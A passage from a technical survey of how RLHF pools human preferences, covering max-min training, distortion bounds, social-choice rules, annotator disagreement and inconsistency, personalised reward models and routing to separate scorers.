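The lower bound on the reward error for a group u is therefore proportional to the share of data from everyone else and to ε, which measures how unusual u's preferences are. Here ε is the distance between u's choice probabilities and those of some other group j, minus the largest such distance between j and any group except u. The bound applies only when ε is positive. With two groups, ε is the distance between them, which is 0.8 in the example. The bound is then 0.18/D for group B and a tenth of that for group A.

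Their other bound concerns the language model. The alignment gap is what group u loses when it gets the model trained on pooled rewards instead of one trained on its own. Both are judged by u's reward, minus the usual penalty for differing from the starting model. The paper gives

gap ≥ λ ε(1 − w_u) / (64 β² L D²),

where β is the strength of the penalty, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and L grows as the model's least likely response becomes rarer. The proof contains a slip. It inserts the bound on the reward error into an expression that contains the square of that error, but leaves ε(1 − w_u) unsquared. At best it supports ε²(1 − w_u)², which is 0.53 for group B instead of 0.73.

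Both results assume unlimited data and a single Bradley–Terry model that can reproduce the mixture exactly, which it usually can't when there are more than two responses. The second bound is also likely to be tiny for a real language model, which gives most possible responses a probability close to zero and so makes L enormous. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, and it does show that one reward can't be ideal for groups that differ, but it gives almost no information about how much those groups lose.

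### Annotators played by GPT-4

In one small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. This conflict is easy to settle, since a review can be both positive and short.

The larger experiment used harder conflicts. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with opposing instructions. For example, one group chose the response that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other chose the one that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model on both groups' choices and varied the ratio between the groups.

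| Majority : minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

When the majority-to-minority ratio rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the minority lost 28 points and the majority gained 5. Most of the minority's loss had already occurred at 2:1. This fits the weighted average, because when two groups want opposite things, even a modest majority determines which response scores higher, and further imbalance only widens the gap between the scores.

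A developer could easily miss this. The last column weights the groups equally, but on a test set with the same 10:1 mixture as the training data, overall accuracy would be 68.9%, slightly higher than the 68.6% at 1:1.

The groups can't have disagreed about everything. If they had judged the same test pairs and always preferred opposite responses, their accuracies would add up to 100%, but at 1:1 they add up to 137%. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a reward model trained on the minority alone, so the exact negative transfer is unknown. But 42% is worse than chance, and a model trained on the minority alone would beat it if it had learned anything at all.

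### Sorting people into groups

The remedy starts by training one reward model per group. Nobody may have recorded who belongs to which group, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer it with expectation maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing the groups and refitting the models:

1. Start with as many reward models as there are supposed to be groups.
2. For each user, multiply together the probabilities that a model gives to all of that user's choices. Assign the user to the model with the highest product.
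3. Retrain each model on the choices of the users assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the assignments settle.

If one model gives a user's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.34 and 0.07, so the user joins the first model's group. A single choice would be weak evidence, but the ratio between the two products grows quickly as choices accumulate. The data must therefore show which choices came from the same person. In the experiments, every user was in the right group after the fourth round.

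The developer still wants one language model, and so needs a rule for combining the rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues borrow one from egalitarian political theory, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible:

maximise over π: min over u of [average r_u under π] − β × (divergence of π from the starting model).

Each training step computes every group's average reward under the current model and updates the model to raise the lowest one. When another group's average becomes the lowest, the updates switch to that group.

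GPT-4 then compared the resulting models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging once by each group's instruction. Each cell gives the win rate for the first group, then for the second. The first group was the majority in the uneven mixtures.

| Groups | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 2:1 | Pooled, 6:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
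| Concise / thorough | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 55.6 / 48.9 | 58.1 / 46.7 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

With uneven data, pooled training left the minority worse off than with the original model in eight of nine cases. The max-min model beat the original for all six groups. But it seems to have learned from evenly divided users, so it is fairer to compare it with the 1:1 column, where its advantage averages about 3 points. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the pattern across the table is more convincing than any one cell.

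Sorting annotators into groups is also easier in simulation than it would be with people. Everyone in a simulated group follows the same one-line instruction, the two groups' instructions are near-opposites, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of groups. Real annotators may differ by degrees, agree with one group about tone and another about length, or fit no group at all. *MaxMin-RLHF* doesn't show what happens when the assumed number of groups is wrong. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging serves minorities poorly, but it too relies on controlled preference data and fixed clusters.

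### When the minority is too small to train on

Training a separate reward model for each group brings back the data shortage that pooling was meant to solve, and max-min training can't help a group whose reward model is mostly noise. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that, under the max-min method, the minority came close to parity with the majority only once it supplied about 20% of the data.

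One proposal is to pool only part of the model. All the groups train a shared layer, meant to capture what everyone values, and each group has its own small set of weights on top. In theory, the reward error then shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's share of it. If the minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its error would be ten times smaller. This improvement has a limit, because each group's own weights must still be learned from that group's choices, which is impossible for a group with no data.

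The experiments used film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue. In the reviews, both groups valued brevity, and the minority also wanted a positive tone. In the maths problems, both valued a correct answer, but the majority wanted it short and the minority wanted it explained step by step. The scores below are for the minority group on the reviews and maths problems, measured with its true reward.

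| Minority's share of data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the reviews, sharing a layer helped at every group size. On the maths problems, it helped up to 10%, but separate models did better from 15%. The maths results are erratic (the separate model did better with 1% than with 5%), so the exact crossover point is unreliable. Still, one would expect such a crossover if a small group lacks data and a larger one is mainly harmed by other people's preferences. Mukherjee and colleagues also designed the review and maths tasks so that the groups had something in common, which favours their method.

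### Does pooling harm people on average?

One could defend the pooled model by saying that minorities lose but people as a whole do well. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, tested that defence mathematically. They let each response have a value between 0 and 1 for each person, and assume that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where u gives the person's values. A high k means that people nearly always choose what is worth more to them. The distortion of a training method is

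the highest average value any permitted model could achieve ÷ the average value of the model the method produces,

in the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

No method can achieve that if each person supplies one comparison. Suppose someone who faces the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1% of the time, so that k = ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Let 18.7% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority's strong preference for a offsets the majority's weak preference against it, so a wins half its comparisons with any other response. The other responses also split evenly against each other. The data therefore doesn't distinguish a from the rest, even though its average value is 0.187 and that of every other response is 0.081. Siththaranjan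 and colleagues had shown that comparisons can hide which response has the higher average value. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average value can be lost as a result, which for large k is a factor of about k/2.

| Method | Distortion, model free to change | Distortion, limited change from starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
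| RLHF | Between about k and the order of k² | At least exponential in k |

Nash learning from human feedback does without scores. It looks for a model whose responses win at least half their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted model, and it may mix several responses to achieve this. Its guarantee has a short proof. One of the rivals it must hold to a draw is the model with the highest average value. For any two responses, the win rate satisfies

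P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ k(L × average value of x − ℓ × average value of y),

with L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k. Put the Nash model in place of x and the best model in place of y. The left side is then at least zero, so the best model's average value is at most L/ℓ times the Nash model's. With k = 4.6, that ratio is 2.34, so the Nash model achieves at least 43% of the best possible average.

RLHF ranks responses by how often they beat a typical response in the data (their Borda count), so the argument has to compare responses indirectly, through that typical response, and applies the factor twice. With k = 4.6, the guarantee falls to 18%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

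The much worse figure for limited change comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can give. In an example with three answers, 96% of people value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 4% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the starting model almost never writes c and the penalty keeps c rare. Answer a beats c 4.4% of the time and b beats c 4.9% of the time, so b gets the higher score and training moves the model from a to b. The average value of b is 0.04, about a fifth of a's. In this case, pooling lets 4% of people overrule the other 96%, most of whom would have chosen a if asked to compare it with b.

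These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues left open how well RLHF does when the compared responses come from the same distribution as the model's own. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, examines the mismatch between the two distributions and analyses RLHF with capped rewards. The paper, which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier one, defends RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential bound is best read as a warning against training on comparisons of responses that the model would rarely write.

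A reward model trained on pooled feedback can contradict even a unanimous preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features. Such a model can rank response 2 above response 1 even though every annotator prefers response 1. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so fitting other pairs that affect the loss more can reverse the ranking of a unanimous pair. The problem is competition for parameters, and a model that could score each response separately wouldn't have it.

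### Which combined reward is well defined

The max-min rule has a difficulty that more data can't fix. Since only differences between scores matter to the predictions, a developer can add any constant to one group's scores. But that may change which group is worst off:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Response b | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
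| Response a, after adding 5 for group 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Response b, after adding 5 for group 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Max-min picks a the first time and b the second, on the same evidence, while the average prefers a by 0.5 both times. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a combined reward must be a weighted sum of the group rewards plus a constant if it is to rank responses the same way for every set of group rewards that fits the data. They regard the plain average over users as the natural choice, since any other weights would count some people more than others.

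A developer therefore can't apply max-min using the comparisons alone. They can still use it if they also choose a zero point, for instance by giving the starting model's average response a score of zero for every group. Max-min would then help whichever group had gained least from training. Averaging also implicitly treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. People who choose more consistently get larger Bradley–Terry scores, so they have more influence on the average even if they care no more than anyone else.

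The earlier example of two populations showed that anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward. Pooled training instead produces a ranking that depends on which responses happened to be in the data. Shirali and colleagues estimated group rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and calculated how pooled training would rank the possible answers. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the ranking for 306 questions and the top-ranked answer for 136, although the average reward would have stayed the same.

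Even a little information about annotators helps a lot. If the data include pairs of comparisons by the same person, a developer can estimate how much people differ over a given pair of responses and approximately correct the training loss, without knowing who the person is or which group they belong to.

If every type of user labels every pair, the average of the types' score differences can be recovered exactly, using only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose one type prefers response 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.4. Both choose response 1 in 36% of cases and both choose response 2 in 6%. The ratio is 6, and its natural logarithm, 1.79, is the sum of the two types' score differences (2.20 and −0.41), so half of it is the average. However, this method discards the 58% of cases in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three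 types, any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right answer must discard every disagreement.

They tried the method on Anthropic's dialogues, relabelled for three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on consensus labels. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get consensus labels, they kept drawing labels for each pair until the three types agreed, which is possible in a simulation but would be expensive with people. They also suggest a more practical approach, which is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the result to relabel the data. This makes full use of the disagreements but requires training and storing several models.

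In theory, sorting annotators by their preferences also requires little data from each person. According to Halpern and colleagues, with one comparison per annotator it is impossible to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences, but two per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of types, under some conditions on the structure of preferences. Dropping annotator identifiers from a dataset permanently removes the record of which comparisons came from the same person.

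### The choice of rule

If a developer deploys one model for everybody, some people will get responses they like less than those from a model specialized for them. This is a fair reply to the complaint that pooling harms minorities, since any other way of producing a single model also harms someone. People still disagree about which rule should decide whose preferences give way.

The rules give different results even in a simple case where group A supplies ten elevenths of the data, group B supplies one eleventh, and their preferences are exactly opposite. If there is no penalty for changing the model, pooled training always gives response 1, which group A prefers. Maximizing the average reward and Nash learning do the same, so the methods with the best case for serving people on average would do nothing here for group B. Max-min, with each group's scores centred on zero, gives each response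 half the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that a model should reflect groups at least weakly in proportion to their size. With exact proportionality, group B would get its preferred response one time in eleven.

A good average also doesn't guarantee anything for a particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes this point about Nash learning and looks for guarantees that cover several overlapping groups at once. Using a separate model for each combination of group memberships could require 2^K models for K groups, or 1,024 for ten, with the data split among them.

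Pooled training also applies a rule, but nobody has to state or defend it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Each group's weight in the average then depends on who happened to be recruited. Shirali and colleagues, who favour the average, accept that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

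A developer can avoid part of the dispute by not requiring one answer for everyone. Halpern and colleagues list several alternatives, including showing users a range of responses, letting them choose among models, and adapting the model to each person. They warn that adapting to each person can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

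## Real annotators: conflict, ambiguity or noise

Each simulated annotator in *MaxMin-RLHF* followed one fixed instruction, so the two groups disagreed in the same way on every prompt. If real annotators behave like that, pooling their feedback harms some of them, and separate models help. But people may also choose differently because the prompt is vague, both responses are good enough, or the same person would have chosen differently on another day. Separate models don't make a vague prompt clearer, and each has less data to average out a person's inconsistent choices.

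### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets with each annotator's answers available. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a person's two scores as that person's preference. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

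They drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, and three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset as a check. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
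| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Most of these are matters of taste or interpretation, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotator error explains only a minority of disagreements. This is evidence against treating every dissenting label as a mistake, but it doesn't show that annotators fall into stable groups. The researchers read each pair and judged what had probably divided people, but they didn't check whether someone who chose the shorter response in one pair also did so in others.

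Annotators can also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", the chatbot described itself as a reliable database in one response and displayed a command prompt in the other. Annotators who disagreed about which was better may have had the same tastes but read the request differently. A clearer prompt would resolve this kind of disagreement, as would a chatbot that asked what the user meant.

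### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Some were trained on the majority's choice for each pair of responses and others on every annotator's choice. Ideally, a reward model would score the two responses far apart when annotators agree and close together when they don't. The researchers tested this by measuring how often a randomly drawn, strongly contested pair had a smaller score gap than a randomly drawn agreed pair, where guessing would give 0.5.

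| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, older training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
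| Probabilities for five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

(For the last three models, detection also uses the predicted spread or probabilities.)

None of the ordinary reward models did better than guessing, and neither did two much larger public models, which scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. An AI judge had the same weakness, picking a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones.

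With all the labels from MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of only 67% on pairs where people agreed. Its preferences were similarly weak on pairs where people disagreed, so their strength didn't indicate who would object.

When annotators split evenly on a pair, training on every label gives both responses the same score only if each pair has many labels. With about four labels per pair and new pairs at test time, the model has to predict from the text alone whether annotators will split.

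The new training method shows that the text does contain some clues about which pairs are contested. Like the older method in the table, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, it predicts a mean and a spread for each response, but it also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. A difference below 0.5 between two sampled scores counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. This improved detection without reducing accuracy. Even so, a developer who used a detector with a score of 0.6 to remove contested pairs would also remove many pairs that annotators agreed on.

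### The same person, asked twice

To find out whether a disagreement is stable, researchers have to ask the same people again. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in existing data, including PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. They found cases where the same person had rated responses to two very similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this test, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs.

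That figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test matches prompts, but people were scoring responses, and they can consistently give different scores to two different answers to the same question. Of the 683 pairs in the main analysis, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. Of those 136, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. A robustness check gives very different totals, with 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. In that check, the rate was almost the same for identical prompts as for loosely similar ones, which suggests that something other than the prompt was driving the scores.

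In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all the same, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real view, and 14 as preferences that the person made up on the spot. But they selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. Eighteen of the 44 involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and only four involved contested values.

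Better evidence comes from PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Most ratings were therefore fairly steady, but a sizeable minority depended on wording, although three pairs are a small basis for estimating a general rate.

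### Why separate models don't cure inconsistency

Suppose people's usual scores for a response have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each person's own scores vary around their usual one with a standard deviation of 20. If 100 people each give one score, the standard error of the average is √((10² + 20²)/100), or about 2.2 points. One score from one person estimates that person's usual score with a standard error of 20, and reducing that to 2.2 would take about 80 scores from the same person. A separate model for each person removes the differences between people but keeps the larger variation within each person, with far less data to average it out.

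Some variation doesn't average out. The two versions of the reactor request had average harm ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction. Both a pooled model and a separate model for each person would learn that effect. To avoid this, the developer has to ask the question in several ways or word it better.

Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently, even if each one answers consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this difference. Each annotator's interpretation is hidden context, so separate models could help, as could clearer instructions.

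Inconsistency would matter less if developers could predict it, but age, gender, race, education, income and political views explained almost none of it among 97 PluriHarms annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and they conclude that unstable judgements make the pooled verdict more permissive. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe requests within a theme would therefore look inconsistent, which may account for part of the result.

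Repeats are cheap to collect. By their estimate, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project adds $250, provided each annotator sees at least 15 to 20 items twice. Preference datasets rarely include repeats, so the split between stable conflict and noise remains very uncertain.

### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can make people disagree even when they would have been happy with either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people whether each response was acceptable. The study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants judged each one. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that a reward model trained to favour a single winner discards other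 responses that most people accept.

The 79% mostly reflects how lenient people were. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each person had accepted each response independently with that probability, a majority would accept a given response 72% of the time, and about 81% of prompts would have at least two such responses. When all three people must accept a response, the share of prompts with several acceptable answers falls to 21.5%, against about 18% expected by chance. The study shows that people often accept more than one answer, as they did in 70% of their judgements, but it gives little evidence that they agreed on which ones.

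This makes pooling less harmful than pairwise accuracy suggests. If two people both accept responses a and b but choose differently when forced to pick one, a pooled model that always produces a fails neither of them, though pairwise accuracy counts an error for the person who chose b. Pooling still hurts users who wanted variety or needed the perspective that the model dropped. For example, a model asked when Malaysia became independent might give only 1957, when Malaya became independent, and never mention 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

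These choices can affect the trained model as well as the measurements. According to Chua and colleagues, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* that a model's learned behaviour can change with the annotators' demographics, the way developers handle disagreement, the rating scale and the training method. Feedback from different groups may therefore produce different models on average, but people within each group may still disagree widely.

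### Experts for demographic groups

If people in the same demographic group judge alike, a model could learn a separate pattern for each group. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes DEM-MoE, a model that predicts the rating a particular person will give a text from the text and the person's identity and demographics. A small network uses all three inputs to choose two or three "experts", subnetworks within the larger model, and combines their predictions. Extra terms in the loss encourage the experts to specialise. Pooling is partial because everyone's ratings train the same model, but different people's ratings can train different experts.

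Xu and colleagues tested it on ratings of single texts rather than choices between pairs. They compared its average error with that of several other models, including one that predicts a single score for everyone.

| Dataset | Annotators | Result for DEM-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 17,172 | Lowest error for every demographic category |
| Offensive comments | 262 | Lowest error for every category except race |
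| Doctors' communication with patients | 589 | Lowest error for every category except gender, where it tied |
| Politeness of emails | 506 | Tied with the best models on gender and education |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 123 | Worse than a fine-tuned Llama model |

The pattern makes sense, since demographics predicted ratings only weakly in the safety data. But DEM-MoE is also given each annotator's identity, so its advantage over a single score for everyone doesn't come purely from demographics. In every dataset except the toxic comments, at least 85% of the annotators appeared in both training and testing, so the model could learn many people's individual habits. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each text, the advantage on toxic comments mostly disappeared.

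Other results suggest that demographic labels add little by themselves. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which descriptions of annotators' demographics did not improve a fine-tuned Llama model. The same kind of model handled demographic differences poorly in three of their own datasets, even though those differences were large.

They also asked language models to play people with given demographics and predict their ratings. The best model, with 70 billion parameters, had a larger average error than guessing the dataset's mean rating on politeness (0.93 against 0.85) and on doctors' communication (1.02 against 0.87), but a smaller one on the other three datasets. Adding such artificial ratings to DEM-MoE's training data helped with offensiveness and safety. However, randomly chosen personas helped more than ones selected to represent different clusters of annotators, which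 suggests that demographics were not the main source of the benefit.

### Modelling the strength of preferences

Another approach avoids labelling people at all. DPO assigns a human choice the probability σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has moved the language model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The number β is the same for every comparison. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let it vary, on the grounds that some preferences are stronger than others. Their method learns a distribution for β and uses

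P(chosen response preferred) = average of σ(βΔ) over that distribution.

Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4, and the model strongly favours the response that a judge rejected, so that Δ = −3. Averaged over the two values of β, the probability of the judge's choice is about 0.09, and the loss is 2.4. With β fixed at its mean of 2.25, the loss would be 6.8. Averaging over β therefore reduces the loss on a label that contradicts the model, so a few dissenting judges have less influence on training.

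This method suits data with erratic labels, but it helps less with stable conflict because β is always positive. It can represent a person who barely cares which response wins, but not one whose preferences are the opposite of what the model has learned. The loss does not distinguish a minority's firm objection from a careless click.

Imai and colleagues compared models trained with DPO and MixDPO against models that had only learned to imitate responses from the same dataset. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on 425 test examples. Community Alignment is a dataset of preferences from different cultures. The last two columns show results for different shapes of the distribution of β.

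| Dataset | Base model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

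The gain on PRISM is substantial with Pythia, but with Llama it is small and could be chance. On Community Alignment with Pythia, even the better version lost to the imitation-only model more often than it won. The gamma version did much worse than DPO on Anthropic's data. The log-normal version is safer, since it never fell below DPO, though its only statistically significant gain was on PRISM.

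Scores from a single AI judge also don't show whether more of PRISM's participants would be satisfied. To check this, Imai and colleagues measured, for each demographic group, how much more probable the trained model made the responses people had chosen than the ones they had rejected. With Pythia on PRISM, this margin rose for every group. But with a lower β, DPO has to increase the margin more to reach the same loss, so a change in the typical β could raise the margin without the model predicting any more people's preferences correctly.

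### A reward model for each person

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for modeling each person's preferences separately, so that people with minority tastes benefit and the majority loses nothing. Personal models could still share part of the reward, much as the groups in *SharedRep-RLHF* share a layer, and Gârbacea would keep some safety rules the same for all users.

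The argument is sound for stable tastes, such as a liking for brevity, but the evidence for the size of the benefit is weaker. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can use a person's past writing and choices. This shows that personal history is informative, but it isn't a comparison between personal and pooled reward models.

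Inconsistency also limits how accurately a personal model can predict someone's choices. Suppose a person reverses 20% of their choices when asked the same questions again, and each choice has the same independent chance e of departing from their usual preference. Then 2e(1 − e) = 0.2, so e is about 0.11, and even a perfect model of that person would match only about 89% of their choices. If a pooled model already matches 80%, personalisation can add at most about 9 points. Without repeated questions, a developer can't tell how much of the remaining 20% is due to personal preferences the model doesn't capture and how much is noise.

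### What annotators are for

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that how a developer should treat a disagreement, even a stable one, depends on why the developer consults annotators. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, so that their decisions bind the developer.

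| Role of annotators | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designer's judgement | People who judge as the designer would | As error |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error, which a vote can reduce |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | As part of the answer, so keep the proportions |
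| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | As a dispute that needs a fair rule |

The case for pooling is clearest when annotators are judging a fact. If five people each have an independent 70% chance of spotting a false statement, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If the same five people are choosing between a short answer and a long one for their own use, their votes express preferences, and a three-to-two majority gives two of them the answer they didn't want.

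When annotators extend the designer's judgement, a minority's loss isn't a failure of the method, because the method never aimed to serve them. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic mostly let the workers who labelled its helpfulness and harmlessness data decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne reads as asking for evidence. A developer who pooled labels from both kinds of project would be combining answers to different questions, even if every annotator were consistent.

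Coyne objects most to designers who claim that annotators play one role while using them in another. A company might remove annotators who disagree with its staff and then say that its model reflects the public's values. The public would seem to share responsibility for the company's choices. Instructions can also cause problems, because an annotator told only to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't know whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own view.

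Coyne recommends dividing annotation into dimensions and choosing what role annotators play in each. A developer might ask doctors whether a medical answer is correct and pool their verdicts. It might also ask a representative sample of people how blunt the answer should be and keep the spread of opinion, and apply its own policy on what the model must refuse.

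## Roleplay, small talk and text writing: routing inputs to separate scorers

A developer who separates feedback by subject or quality ends up with several scorers and must decide which one should judge a new response. Routing sends each input to the model that seems to suit it, much as HIPI assigned recorded robot movements to tasks. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) first measured what one reward model lost by training on several kinds of conversation, then built a router to avoid the loss.

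### What pooling cost

Quan's data are almost entirely in Chinese. People ranked several responses to each prompt, and two annotators agreed on each final ranking. The first experiment used three categories: roleplay (4,150 prompts in the full dataset), small talk (3,315) and text creation (6,498). The table gives accuracy on each category for every combination of training data.

| Training data | Roleplay | Small talk | Text creation |
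|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Small talk | 52.4% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Text creation | 50.8% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| Roleplay and small talk | 54.2% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| Roleplay and text creation | 53.3% | 50.9% | 55.6% |
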